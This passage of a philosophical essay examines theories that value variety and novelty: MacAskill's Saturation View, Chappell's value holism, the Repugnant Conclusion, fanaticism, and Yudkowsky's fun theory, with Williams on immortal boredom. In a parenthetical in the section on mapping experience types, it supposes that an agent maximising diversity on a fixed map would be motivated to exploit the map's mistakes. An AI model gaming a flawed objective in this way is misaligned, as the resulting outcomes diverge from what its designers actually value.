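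In one of his examples, two good experiences at a corner have a total welfare of 8, which adds 2 to each of four cells. A third, worth 6, is at the side cell next to that corner and adds 1 to each of six cells. Four cells now have an intensity of 3 and an illumination of 0.75, and two have an intensity of 1 and an illumination of 0.5, for a total of 4. A bad experience of −4 at another corner subtracts 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the world is worth 2. On this grid, a world of copies of one type can never reach 6, while a varied world can get as close to 9 as one likes.

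These numbers bear on Yudkowsky's claim that endlessly replaying the best experience would leave a future with almost nothing of worth. On the grid, a monoculture can still achieve nearly two-thirds of the maximum. But MacAskill thinks the real space is far larger, with at least trillions of trillions of cells, so a monoculture would light only a minute fraction of it. He adds that even a joyful and diverse future could fall far short if it contained only human-like lives and no alien or artificial ones. The replay would lose almost everything if there are a great many types and each has a low ceiling, even if variety doesn't act like a factor in a product.

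### Why copies keep most of their value

The w/(1 + w) illustration discounts copies much more steeply than the theory needs to, since a second unit in the same type adds only a third as much value as the first. MacAskill wants the discount to be negligible until there are enormous numbers of near-duplicates. He writes that two identical blissful lives are a lot better than one, and that the copy adds almost as much as the original.

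One way to get this result is to choose a very large unit of intensity. If it took a trillion units of welfare to bring a type halfway to its ceiling, a type with a thousand units would lose about one part in a billion. Another way, which MacAskill suggests, is to change the curve to x/(1 + xᵏ)^(1/k), which equals x/(1 + x) when k is 1 but stays nearly straight for longer when k is large.

| Intensity | Illumination with k = 1 | Illumination with k = 10 |
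|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.933 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1.000 (rounded) |

When k is 10, value grows almost exactly as it would under addition until it reaches half of what is available, and then the curve flattens quickly.

Experiences of different types also add up exactly if they don't light any of the same points. MacAskill assumes that each experience lights only a tiny part of the space, so two small populations will rarely overlap. For ordinary choices, his theory therefore gives nearly the same answers as the *total view*, which adds up everyone's welfare. He compares the total view to Newtonian mechanics, which works well until conditions become extreme.

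On the Saturation View, an exact copy of a life and a nearly exact copy are worth about the same. The view is easily confused with *Unification*, Nick Bostrom's name for the idea that two brains in exactly the same state produce only one experience between them. But if Unification is true, an exact copy of a blissful life adds nothing, while a copy in which some background object is a slightly different shade adds the full value of a new life. The best future would then contain a huge number of lives that differ only in trivial details.

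### Chappell's value holism

Richard Yetter Chappell had argued for a less precise version of the idea fifteen years earlier. His *Value Holism* (2011) rejects the assumption that we can work out the value of a part without knowing what else exists. He starts with a single life, arguing that a 25-year-old should prefer dying at 75 to an even chance of living to 125 or dying now, although both options offer an average of fifty more years. The second fifty years may be just as pleasant as the first, but they add less to what she wants from her life as a whole.

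Chappell then applies the same thinking to populations and proposes the *diversity principle*: "Multiple evaluands count for less the less distinct they are." (An evaluand is anything that has value, such as a life or an experience.) He leaves open which differences count, though he thinks lifestyles and basic goals matter more than location or hair colour. He also leaves open whether it matters if one kind of life has many more copies than another.

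One of Chappell's examples shows how much stronger his diversity principle might be than the Saturation View. In it, you are a conscious computer program about to be copied a hundred times. Ninety-five copies will have exactly the same future, and the other five will each have a different one. You can improve either the future that the ninety-five share or the five distinct ones. Chappell says that choosing the five would show a strong commitment to the diversity principle. On the Saturation View, if the improvement was the same for each copy, helping the ninety-five would be worth nearly nineteen times as much as helping the five, because ninety-five copies are far too few to fill a type.

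The theories could also disagree about Nietzsche's idea that the history of the world repeats itself. Chappell thinks that anyone who doubts that such repetition matters must be relying on something like his principle. But on the Saturation View, a second run of history could be worth almost as much as the first, and only a vast number of runs would make the next one nearly worthless. The Saturation View therefore doesn't capture the intuition that a single repeat would add nothing.

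### Barely good lives and long shots

Derek Parfit showed that the total view leads to what he called the *Repugnant Conclusion*. On that view, a large enough world of lives barely worth living is better than any given world, however good the lives in it are, because the small amounts of welfare add up.

His *Mere Addition Paradox* reaches the same result in two steps. The first takes a world of excellent lives, improves them slightly, and adds a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living, which seems no worse. The second shares out the welfare equally while raising the average, which seems better but leaves everyone with a life barely worth living.

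MacAskill objects that the second step may destroy variety. If each of the eight outer types on his grid has 10⁴⁹ experiences with a welfare of 10, the world is worth almost 9. A world with only barely good experiences is worth less than 1, however many it contains, because they add value only in the middle cell.

MacAskill's solution to the Repugnant Conclusion assumes that barely good experiences are limited to certain types, which he calls *low-welfare confinement*. If they could be of any type, enough of them would cover every type, and the Repugnant Conclusion would return. MacAskill argues that some experiences, such as creative insight, don't come in barely good forms. This is plausible for single experiences but less so for whole lives, because a life can contain great joys and terrible suffering that nearly cancel out. He prefers to apply the theory to experiences, and accepts that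 a world of such mixed lives could then be better than a world of excellent ones, a version of the conclusion he doesn't find repugnant.

His other defence is that the space of types should fit our moral judgements, including the judgement that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. This is a legitimate way to build a theory, but it means he assumes that the conclusion is false instead of showing that it is.

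Valuing variety does not by itself block the Repugnant Conclusion. Livermore gives weight to variety alongside the amount and distribution of welfare, and still finds that for any world of excellent lives, there is a better world with more people, more variety, or both, in which every life is barely worth living. Chappell thinks this version may be acceptable. He finds a world of endless "muzak and potatoes", Parfit's picture of a barely good life, dreary because it is always the same. The world would seem less repugnant to him if each modest life contributed something distinctive.

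The ceiling on value also changes how the theory treats gambles. On the total view, a tiny chance of a sufficiently vast payoff is better than any guaranteed good outcome, an implication that philosophers call *fanaticism*. On the Saturation View, if V(B) is the value of a guaranteed outcome B and Vmax is the upper limit, B is better than any gamble that offers nothing with probability 1 − p and some prize with probability p, provided that

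p < V(B) / Vmax.

On the nine-cell grid, a guaranteed world worth 6 beats every gamble with less than a two-thirds chance of success, whatever the prize.

This gives MacAskill an answer to a well-known argument for fanaticism. Most people would give up a guaranteed good outcome for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten times as much welfare. If they accept the same trade 50,000 times, they end up with about 2 chances in 10²² of winning 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the original amount. MacAskill would stop when the only way to get ten times as much welfare was to add near-duplicates of experiences that were already abundant. A logarithm, which rises ever more slowly but has no ceiling, would also end the trades eventually. It would still allow fanaticism, because a vast enough prize would justify a gamble with any chance of success, however small. A reader of the Forethought summary notes that the Repugnant Conclusion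 would also return, since a large enough population of barely good lives would again outweigh a smaller population of excellent ones.

### Suffering in many beings

The same ceiling causes trouble when it is applied to bad experiences. If the w/(1 + w) illustration is used for suffering, a world with 1,000 units of one kind of torment has a value of −0.9990. Another 1,000 units lower this to −0.9995, a loss of only 0.0005. A new kind of pleasure with a welfare of just 0.001 adds about 0.0010, so adding both the extra torment and the pleasure would be better than adding neither.

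MacAskill calls this the *cheap suffering* problem, and he considers his view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. He could make the problem much rarer by setting the ceiling so high that only astronomical numbers of near-identical torments would come close to it, but he admits the problem would remain in principle.

He could also let suffering add up without limit and apply saturation only to good experiences. But then one should accept certain enormous suffering over a near-certain utopia that carried a minuscule chance of some far greater amount of suffering. Enough barely bad lives could also outweigh any amount of bliss. These are negative versions of the results that the ceiling was meant to prevent. A third option is to limit both good and bad value, but set the limit on bad value further from zero. No amount of happiness could then make up for some large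 and diverse populations of suffering people.

This difficulty arises for any theory that limits how bad things can get and maximises expected value, not just for saturation. MacAskill imagines a universe that is equally likely to be empty or to contain an enormous amount of suffering. One option adds a barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it isn't. Any such theory will favour this option if there is enough suffering already. He concludes that we have to accept fanaticism, accept verdicts like this one, or stop maximising expected value.

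The last section described a similar conflict within a single life, but here the victims are different people. Someone whose thousandth day of pain is like the first has at least lived through the earlier days. A newly created victim has no such history, and similar suffering by strangers does not make hers easier to bear. The discount is therefore harder to defend across people than within a life.

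MacAskill imagines a *Diverse Hell*, in which everyone suffers a different torture, and a *Uniform Hell*, in which everyone is a copy of the worst-off person in the first. A symmetrical theory can imply that Diverse Hell is worse, although everyone in Uniform Hell suffers at least as much. MacAskill weakly agrees that it is worse, but says his intuitions are mixed. He suggests that defenders who disagree could treat all suffering as a single type. Variety would then not affect how bad a hell is, but if additional suffering still counted for less and less, every pain would reduce the weight of every other pain, whatever its kind.

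*On Building Omelas for Shrimp*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies a stronger rule to farming. It supposes that exact duplicates don't count at all, and guesses that about 10 billion distinct shrimp lives are possible, based on 10,000 kinds of mind and a million kinds of environment. Farms kill about 500 billion shrimp a year, so the average life would have about fifty instances. Improving a tenth of the farms would then achieve almost nothing, because the same bad lives would continue in the others. Making the farms more uniform could be an improvement even if it made the average shrimp's life worse. In the extreme case, trillions of shrimp suffering identically would count as one.

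A commenter replies that if you were being tortured, it would be horrible to create a copy of you suffering in the same way. The author admits that torturing two identical bodies seems worse than torturing one, and calls the numbers complete guesses. Chappell finds a similar implication for hens in factory farms disconcerting, though he thinks our intuitions about human torture assume victims with different memories and thoughts. The objection is weaker against the Saturation View, since fifty duplicates would keep almost all their weight, but the view would still have to count identical suffering for less at a large enough scale.

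### From one life to many

MacAskill asks people who don't prefer Variety to consider their own lives. Many would choose a long life with many wonderful experiences over one superb moment repeated endlessly, even if the repetition would never bore them. He argues that utilitarians don't treat the boundaries between people as morally fundamental, so if we should choose for everyone as we would choose for one person, we should want variety in the world too.

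But a person who chooses a varied life gets to live it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes particular people worse off and nobody better off. The universe becomes more varied, but none of those people benefits from that.

MacAskill replies that the same is true of moments within a life. If you choose variety, the moment that could have been your best is only very good and no other moment improves, yet your life as a whole is richer. He also points out that anyone who values art or nature apart from its benefits to people already rejects the strict Pareto principle.

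The second reply is correct, but the first relies on the claim in dispute. A person remembers many of the moments in their life, makes plans that connect them, and can care about the life they form, but nobody has that relation to all the lives in a world.

MacAskill distinguishes two approaches that deny that the boundaries between people matter morally. A "uniting" approach treats all beings as parts of one collective person, while a "disuniting" approach treats every moment of experience separately. The disuniting approach leads most naturally to the total view, so doubts about the importance of persons are not enough to reach the Saturation View. MacAskill also needs a reason to unite lives instead of dividing them into moments.

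Chappell offers a different defence, arguing that total utilitarians can't reject value that belongs to the world as a whole on the grounds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. They already think it would be better to create more happy people, even though failing to create them is worse for nobody. This removes one objection to valuing diversity across lives, but it doesn't show that diversity has value.

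### Distant duplicates

If copies count for less, the value of your life may depend on whether a copy of it exists in another galaxy. Philosophers have long raised a similar objection to ranking worlds by average welfare. Whether it is good to create someone today would depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which seems absurd. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears raise a similar objection in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* against a theory that adds up the average welfare of each generation, because it still lets the value of a new life depend on lives that seem irrelevant.

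MacAskill replies that distant lives affect our choices much less often on his view. If the Egyptians' experiences fall in a different part of the space from ours, they make no difference to our choices. If they fall in the same part, they make almost no difference until there are enormous numbers of them. If perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, he thinks it would be natural to create something new instead of another replica.

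This answer is reasonable for decisions about whom to create, but less convincing when people already exist and need help. Livermore imagines having to give a medicine either to a small group with a rare culture or to an equal number of people from a large, uniform one. Valuing diversity gives us a reason to save the first group, but he thinks the principle of equal respect may override it. A major reason MacAskill applies the theory to experiences instead of whole lives is to avoid favouring unusual people in this way. This reduces the problem, since unusual people have many ordinary experiences, but doesn't remove it if they also have unusual experiences more often than other people do.

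A commenter on MacAskill's post raises the harder case of a universe so infinite and varied that every type of experience may already exist infinitely many times. Every part of the space would then be fully lit, so nothing we did could add value. In the Forethought draft, MacAskill accepts that we may live in such a world. He suggests measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so that one more good experience would still make the world infinitesimally better.

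That would break ties, but it gives ordinary good deeds very little weight. Even the smallest chance of lighting a dark part of the space would outweigh saving any finite number of lives in the parts already fully lit. This resembles the fanaticism about tiny probabilities that the ceiling otherwise prevents.

### Who draws the map

Like the halving rule, the theory depends on which experiences count as similar, and changing that classification can reverse its ranking of two worlds even when the people and their welfare stay the same. Suppose one world contains 60 units of welfare from Haydn and 60 from Mozart, and another contains 50 from Haydn and 50 from hiking. Under the w/(1 + w) rule, if Haydn and Mozart count as different types, the first world is slightly better, at 1.97 to 1.96. If they count as the same type, the second is almost twice as good, at 1.96 to 0.99.

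MacAskill says we should, for now, treat the types, distances and sizes as mathematical structures that produce the theory he wants. He leaves open whether an independent notion of similarity could support them. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that the map therefore rests on no independent facts and is only fitted to its makers' moral intuitions.

Chappell anticipated this objection, which he compares to fitting a curve to data. He replies that moral philosophers often adjust general principles and judgements about cases until they agree, but he allows that theories without such adjustments have the advantage of simplicity. The reply is fair as far as it goes. If people used their judgements about some cases to draw the map, and it then gave convincing answers in others, that would be evidence for it. At present there is no map to test, only a list of properties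 that it should have. (An agent that maximised diversity on a fixed map would also have an incentive to exploit its mistakes.)

### Order in time

The Saturation View scores a whole world using the type and welfare of each experience, but not its date. If every concert in history happened before every hike, or after, the total would be the same as long as the experiences themselves didn't change. The view therefore values variety but gives no separate value to novelty. Order can matter only within a single experience, whose type can include the rise and fall of feeling.

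The view doesn't fit well with one of MacAskill's own arguments. He says that the first creation of Michelangelo's *David* was worth more than any replica, and that reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. These examples are persuasive largely because one thing came first. On his theory, a thousand experiences of reaching the Pole can be worth less than a thousand times the value of one, but if the thousandth explorer had the same kind of experience as the first and enjoyed it equally, the two experiences would contribute equally to the world.

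If the view applies to experiences, the way variety is distributed among people also makes no difference to a world's value. Suppose there are ten people and ten types of experience. In one world, everyone has one unit of welfare from each type. In another, each person has ten units from a single type, different from everyone else's, and repeats the same moment over and over. Both worlds contain ten units of each type, so both are worth 9.09 in the simplified illustration. But everyone in the second world lives the endless repetition that MacAskill thinks most of us would refuse for ourselves.

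He mentions a two-stage version that could distinguish these worlds. It would first apply saturation to the experiences within each life, so that repetition made the life less valuable, and then to the lives within the world. This would give some weight to variety in each person's life, but the order of experiences would still not matter unless the first stage took their dates into account.

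## The view that novelty matters because it brings learning

The Saturation View ignores the order of experiences and takes as given which experiences are alike. Eliezer Yudkowsky's fun theory, which asks what would make a very long future worth living in, addresses both points. It counts an activity as new to someone if it teaches her something she did not already know. Order therefore matters, because what is new to her depends on what she has already learned. Two activities are alike to the extent that learning from one leaves less to learn from the other.

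*Fun Theory*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the field through questions such as how much fun there is in the universe and whether we will ever run out of it. Yudkowsky developed most of the theory in a series of essays in 2008 and 2009, partly to answer a complaint by George Orwell and others that no author seems able to imagine a utopia where anyone would want to live. His earlier essay *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002) already held that endless fun requires endless novelty, and that the novelty has to be real to a mind whose sense of what is new nobody has tampered with.

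### What a Rubik's Cube can teach

The main example in *Complex Novelty* is a person who has never seen anything like a Rubik's Cube. To solve it, she has to discover that a fixed sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest in place. She may also discover parity, which explains why no sequence of turns can produce certain arrangements. A second scrambled Cube may still be hard enough to be worth solving, but it can't surprise her in the same way. Yudkowsky doubts that even a four-dimensional version would teach her anything as fundamental as parity.

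Greg Egan's immortal character Peer, who carves table legs, fails the same test. Yudkowsky could imagine carving one leg, if there were something non-obvious to learn from it, but not 162,329. Peer's fascination with the work makes no difference, because the test is about what he learns.

The test can be written as a simple rule in which an activity's novelty is the number of lessons it contains that the person hasn't learned yet. Suppose an ordinary Cube contains five lessons and the larger 4×4×4 Cube contains the same five and one more.

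| Order | First activity | Second activity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Cube, then another ordinary Cube | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Ordinary Cube, then 4×4×4 Cube | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 4×4×4 Cube, then ordinary Cube | 6 | 0 | 6 |

On this view, how similar two experiences are depends on which comes first. The larger Cube is slightly new to someone who knows the smaller one, but the smaller one isn't new at all to someone who knows the larger. On MacAskill's map of experiences, order makes no difference, so Haydn is as far from Mozart as Mozart is from Haydn.

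So far the total is the same in either order, as it was for the drone that earned nothing for covering the same ground twice. The order matters once some lessons depend on others. Yudkowsky says it is easier to invent group theory, the branch of mathematics that describes the Cube's moves, after solving a Cube. Suppose a course in group theory teaches ten further lessons to someone who has solved one, but only three to a beginner, who can't follow the rest. Taking the Cube first gives 5 + 10 = 15 lessons, and taking the course first gives 3 + 5 = 8. The halving rule and the Saturation View would score both orders equally. A theory based on learning can rank the life with the Cube first higher, because it takes into account what each experience prepares a person for.

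Counting lessons is too crude, though, because some matter more than others. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has used up the deep insights and is left to enjoy discovering that 845 times 109 is 92,105. That truth is new, but it hardly helps with anything else. He calls an insight deep when it makes many later problems easier. Deeper insights therefore make more problems too easy to be interesting, which is why he says that learning is fun but "uses up fun."

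The learning test also changes the verdict on some earlier cases. In the comparison between Vera, who took up mathematics, and Mona, who kept playing the violin, the knowledge Vera gained looked like a distraction from the question of whether variety matters. On Yudkowsky's view, that knowledge is a large part of what makes Vera's life better. The woman who hears the same superb programme every night is missing something too, but only once she has nothing left to learn from it. A reader of one of his later essays doubts that even this is a loss, asking whether a musician who has spent a lifetime analysing a Bach partita stops caring about it. If she doesn't, either she still has something to learn from the partita or she loves it for reasons unrelated to learning. The second possibility is a problem for the theory, at least if it is meant to cover everything worth doing.

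### Breathing, games and thinking

If only learning kept an activity from being boring, breathing would be boring. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) therefore limits the demand for novelty to a middle level of activity. Repetition is harmless in low-level processes, such as breathing and cell division, which have few possible variations and support everything else we do. It is also harmless in very general activities, such as thinking, because what we think about keeps changing. Games, stories, projects and conversations lie in between, and Yudkowsky thinks we should look for novelty there.

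His example of the wrong kind of repetition is playing one level of *Super Mario Bros.* until the end of time. Changing the colours of the pixels slightly on each attempt would not help. The original game's screen was 256 pixels wide and 240 high, so even with only two shades per pixel there are more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ ways to colour it. If every different picture counted as a new experience, the player would never run out of them, but a player who has learned where to jump in one version knows where to jump in all of them. Colour could make a new game if it carried information that the player had to work out. If red platforms collapsed, for instance, adding a single one would bring more novelty than recolouring the entire level.

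For the highest level, Yudkowsky imagines a scientist who becomes bored with changing her beliefs in response to evidence and decides to believe whatever she reads on an anonymous message board. By curing her boredom this way, she would lose all the discoveries that the habit makes possible. He also imagines a conscious version of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that enjoys its games because no two are alike. One day it sees its own program and finds the same routines evaluating and sorting the positions on every move. He admits to a small fear that understanding intelligence would affect him the same way, though he doesn't expect it to, and he thinks a mind that could edit itself might reasonably exempt such self-knowledge from boredom.

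That exemption looks a lot like what Peer did to himself. If the chess player may switch off its boredom with its own code, why can't Peer switch off his boredom with table legs? *Singularity Fun Theory* begins to answer this with the case of Carol, who has to carry out by hand a computation that amounts to a superintelligence having fun. Carol would quickly get bored because she sees only the steps, but the superintelligence has no reason to be bored. Similarly, the chess player's games still vary after it stops minding the code, whereas Peer's repetition supports nothing varied at a higher level.

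Several readers of *In Praise of Boredom* thought one rule could replace the levels, namely that we don't get bored with things we do unconsciously or as a means to something else. This explains why we don't get bored with breathing, jumping in a video game, or driving a familiar route while thinking about dinner. But the rule exempts too much. Peer carves each table leg as a means to reaching 200,000, so the rule would exempt his carving too, unless we first decide which goals are worth having.

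The levels are less definite than they sound. Someone could describe Peer's whole career, from opera to neuroscience to carpentry, as a varied life that includes a long stretch of woodwork, and a critic could describe all of chess as moving pieces around a board. Learning keeps the choice of level from being arbitrary, because how much one game of chess teaches about the next depends on who is playing but not on how we describe the games.

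### What a good future needs besides novelty

Yudkowsky doesn't think a long series of unconnected lessons would make a good life, even though it would pass the learning test. *31 Laws of Fun*, his summary of the essays, says that playing one great video game after another does not add up to a life story, however complex the games are. It also says that people's actions should have lasting consequences, and that their lives should keep getting better in ways they look forward to without knowing the details.

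Many of the other laws concern people's control over their lives and their relationships with others. People should plan their own futures and do things with their own brains and bodies, without vastly superior minds overshadowing them. They should have a realistic chance of being good at something within a community much smaller than the whole world, and deal with other people who are as complicated as they are. Hard challenges should replace drudgery, and extra options should not count as improvements just because people can decline them.

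Some of these laws limit the pursuit of learning. Telling people truths they haven't worked out for themselves is usually the fastest way to teach them, but Yudkowsky says it is not always kind. He also wants people's intelligence to grow fast enough for them to make sense of what they have already lived through, but not so fast that they can't absorb the increase. He offers no formula for trading off these requirements, and leaves satisfying them all at once "as an exercise to the reader".

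### Would any capable agent want novelty?

Some people think a preference for novelty needs no special protection, since any intelligent agent would have one. An agent that keeps doing the same thing can get stuck with a poor method, whatever its goal. To do science or build spaceships, it needs to try new approaches and abandon those that have stopped producing results. On this account, human boredom is a rough version of what any efficient searcher does, and a machine that pursued its goals well would become bored without being programmed to.

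Yudkowsky replies that efficient agents explore only for a while. *In Praise of Boredom* illustrates this with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It devotes many resources to research at first, then shifts them to production as the research yields less. It may do much of its exploring by abstract reasoning, which doesn't even require trying many different things. Yudkowsky thinks the steady supply of novelty that people want is a *terminal* value, wanted for its own sake, whatever use it had in evolution. One of Bostrom's hypotheses in *Deep Utopia* is that our interest in interesting things began as an instinct for learning.

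Yudkowsky argues for this picture without proving it, but a well-known mathematical result supports him. In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins studied repeated choices among a fixed set of options whose payoffs vary randomly around unknown averages. They showed that the best rules keep trying the inferior options, but that the number of rounds spent on them grows only with the logarithm of the total number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million roughly doubles this exploration, so its share of the rounds falls by a factor of about 500.

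The result assumes that the options and their average payoffs stay the same. In a changing world, an agent has to keep exploring to check whether its favourite option is still the best. Even then, it might only need to keep sampling the same few options, which would look repetitive to us. An agent with full control over its surroundings, like the one in the replay scenario, could also prevent most of the changes that make checking worthwhile.

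The two sides agree more than they seem to about how such an agent would behave. A gold-mining machine, an example from the other side of the argument, would give up on research that never turned a profit but would keep digging indefinitely, as Yudkowsky predicts. If "boredom" means only that an agent drops activities that no longer serve its goal, then nearly every capable agent would have it, but it would not stop the agent from endlessly repeating an activity that served the goal perfectly.

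A different defence of boredom treats it as a way of keeping options open. Suppose an agent tries to maximise V, the number of future states it could still reach. It feels good when V rises and bad when V falls, so its reward at time t is

R(t) = V(t) − V(t − 1) + c,

where c is a constant. If V stops changing, the agent's reward is c in every period. With a positive c, it would be blissful forever, and with a negative c, it would suffer. Humans seem to have a negative c, which we experience as boredom, and this may be useful because it drives us away from situations that are merely better than the nearby alternatives. Removing boredom would then make us feel better without improving V, which is what the feeling was for.

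The constant can't do this by itself. Adding the same amount to the reward in every period doesn't change how plans of a given length rank, so an agent that plans ahead would suffer from a negative c without acting any differently. The constant would change the behavior only of a simpler learner that tries something else whenever its reward falls below zero. This may describe people fairly well, but it means that an agent good enough at planning would not need boredom.

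V is also the wrong measure for a defence of novelty, because it reflects the options someone has, whether or not she uses them. Someone who could do anything she liked tomorrow, but who chooses the same concert every evening, still has all her options open. The agent in the replay scenario may have more options than anyone in history. The account explains why we should be wary of trapping ourselves in one way of life, but someone who wants novelty also wants to use her options.

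### People who are happy to repeat what works

If a preference for novelty is a contingent product of evolution, other species might want more or less of it than we do. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who are satisfied by new pixel colours, and whose civilisation would seem monotonous to us. He also imagines aliens who might look at one day in one human life and see no reason to watch the rest. He thinks we would find this second group too restless to become good at anything. He also thinks two species with a similar taste for new insights might enjoy visiting each other.

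The economist Robin Hanson, who shared a blog with Yudkowsky at the time, suggested that humans already differ in this way. In a comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, he asked whether Yudkowsky had described the human idea of boredom or just his own. Hanson said that plenty of people are content to keep winning with the same approach year after year, as long as it brings money, status and sex. When they want something new, such as the latest car or a promotion, he said, they want it because it signals status, not because it will teach them anything.

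Another commenter replied that these lives look repetitive only from a distance. Most people who do the same job for years still have new experiences and learn from them, and would find a life as static as a single video-game level unbearable. This is plausible, but it defends the theory by counting small differences as novelty, and a critic could ask why the differences between one successful year and the next matter more than differences in the grain of Peer's table legs. Hanson's examples have a weakness too, because people may repeat a profitable routine for the money and look for variety at weekends. Neither offered evidence of how common each attitude is.

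Hanson's objection is strongest against Yudkowsky's claim to be describing human values in general. If many people would still prefer repetition after thinking carefully about it, a future designed around ever-deeper insight would suit Yudkowsky better than it would suit them. The objection doesn't show that contented repetition is as good as learning, since people can be content with less than they could have. One reader compared people who happily play *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who always need the next *Final Fantasy*, and pointed out that the second group may need rapidly growing resources to stay entertained. With equal shares, the *Mario Kart* players could enjoy themselves for much longer.

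Hanson raised a related doubt years later, in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*. He thinks Bostrom's picture of a fulfilling future reflects the values of academics in rich Western societies and offers little to people who care about honour, conquest or having countless descendants. He expects the values of advanced creatures to be even stranger.

### Running out of reasons to live

If learning matters in the way Yudkowsky thinks, a very long life can stay good only if there is always more to learn. Bernard Williams had already given a reason to doubt this in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who has taken an elixir of life and remained 42 years old for three centuries. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything, and in the end she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

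Williams's argument depends on *categorical* desires, which give a person a reason to go on living, such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up. Other desires are conditional on being alive, such as the wish to avoid toothache for as long as one lives. He thinks a person's character determines which categorical desires she can have. If her character stays the same, then eventually everything that could happen to her and make sense to her will already have happened. If her character changes enough to give her new desires, she may have no reason now to look forward to that future, because it won't satisfy the desires she has now.

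Williams considers whether endless intellectual inquiry, which is close to what Yudkowsky recommends, might be an exception. If the inquiry absorbs a person because it suits her particular interests, he sees no reason to think those interests will last forever. If she loses herself in it completely, she hopes only that it will continue, and someone else could carry it on just as well.

John Martin Fischer's defence of repeatable pleasures doesn't fully answer Williams. In *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, August Gorman doubts that good meals and kisses could give someone a reason to continue for billions of years, because boredom depends on whether anything seems interesting and worthwhile, and it can spoil pleasures that are still available. The dangerous kind is what Gorman calls *insurmountable* boredom. Someone who has watched *The Wizard of Oz* five times in a row may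 wrongly feel that it has nothing left to offer, but after the hundredth time she may be right.

Fischer and Ben Mitchell-Yellin criticised people who worry about immortality for imagining life's projects as a library with a finite number of books. Gorman answers that the library that matters is each person's own. There may be infinitely many projects in the world, but a person can use only the ones she is able to care about, and needing an interest doesn't create one. Someone might listen to opera repeatedly to share a grandmother's passion for it and never come to like it.

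A single project could last forever if it kept producing new challenges. Gorman doubts that a musician who sets out to master every instrument could keep finding such challenges by inventing new instruments, since these may not be interestingly different. Trying to paint one's best picture yet is more promising. The painter can never finally achieve this goal as long as she doesn't know that she has reached her limit, and her techniques and subjects may keep changing. But nobody knows whether she could care about painting for a million years, and Gorman concludes that no one should be confident that they would enjoy or hate eternal life.

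### Minds that grow

Yudkowsky's answer is to let the mind grow. In *Complex Novelty* he calls the problems that are worthwhile to a given mind its *Fun Space*. These problems are hard enough to occupy the mind but easy enough for it to learn from. As the mind learns, some problems become too easy and leave the space, while others that used to be impossible enter it. A more intelligent mind tires of any particular problem sooner, but it can understand problems that a simpler mind can't. Humans find many chimpanzee pastimes dull, yet they seem to have far more kinds of fun than chimpanzees do.

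Fun Space must be smaller than the space of all problems a mind can represent, because many problems teach the same lesson. The number of representable problems grows roughly as 2ᴺ, where N is the size of the mind. Yudkowsky argues that even if Fun Space grew only as N², each level would offer more fun than anyone would want to stay for.

His conclusion is sensitive to the rate of growth. Suppose someone uses up one worthwhile problem a day, and let F(N) be the total number of problems that are worthwhile for a mind of some size up to N. The table gives the size, in arbitrary units, that her mind must have reached to avoid running out of problems.

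| Growth of Fun Space | Size needed after 1,000 years | Size needed after 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| F(N) = 2ᴺ | about 18 | about 28 |
| F(N) = N² | about 600 | about 19,000 |
| F(N) = log₂ N | a number with about 110,000 digits | a number with about 110 million digits |

In every row, a mind that stops growing eventually runs out. Modest growth would be enough to prevent this in the first two rows, but in the third, no mind that could fit in the universe would last a thousand years. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky recognises this danger and answers that the step from apes to humans suggests rapid growth, but he admits that proving this would take a more mathematical theory than he had. A single comparison between two related species is weak evidence about minds a million times larger.

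Yudkowsky and Williams therefore agree that a person who stays as she is will, given unlimited time, exhaust what she can find interesting. They disagree about whether growth solves the problem. Yudkowsky accepts that people will have to move on from each level before they have explored more than a tiny part of it, and he calls this as much tragedy as a better existence could need. Williams would ask whether the vast mind at the end is still her, and whether she has any reason to want its pleasures now. The transformation is easier to accept if it is gradual. A child of ten has little interest in most of what she will care about at fifty, but growing up isn't a misfortune for her, and she may want to grow without knowing what she will become. Whether the same is true of growth over a million years is a question about personal identity, which we can't answer by estimating the size of Fun Space.

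### Busy beavers

Yudkowsky cites the *busy beaver* problem as evidence that deep insights never run out. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols on a tape. BB(N) is the largest number of steps that a machine with N internal states can take from a blank tape before it stops, excluding machines that never stop. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

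No single program can compute BB(N) for every N. If one could, we could find out whether a given machine ever stops by running it for BB(N) steps and checking whether it was still going. The values also grow faster than any function that a program can compute. Yudkowsky takes this to suggest that larger machines keep showing new and interesting behaviour, which nobody could fully predict from a theory of the smaller ones. He calls the argument suggestive and inconclusive.

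When he wrote in 2008, mathematicians believed that BB(5) was 47,176,870 but couldn't prove it. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration of mostly amateur researchers, completed a proof and had a computer check it. The proof covers 181,385,789 machines, and general methods were enough for all but thirteen, which needed individual arguments. BB(6) remains unknown. Finding it requires determining whether a machine nicknamed Antihydra ever stops, which depends on an unsolved problem in number theory that resembles the Collatz conjecture.

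These results support both sides. Going from five states to six leads to a problem that existing methods can't solve, as Yudkowsky would expect. But the same few techniques solved nearly all of the five-state machines, and anyone who had examined them one at a time would have spent most of her life on work as repetitive as carving table legs. Even if new insights never run out, long stretches of repetitive work could separate them.

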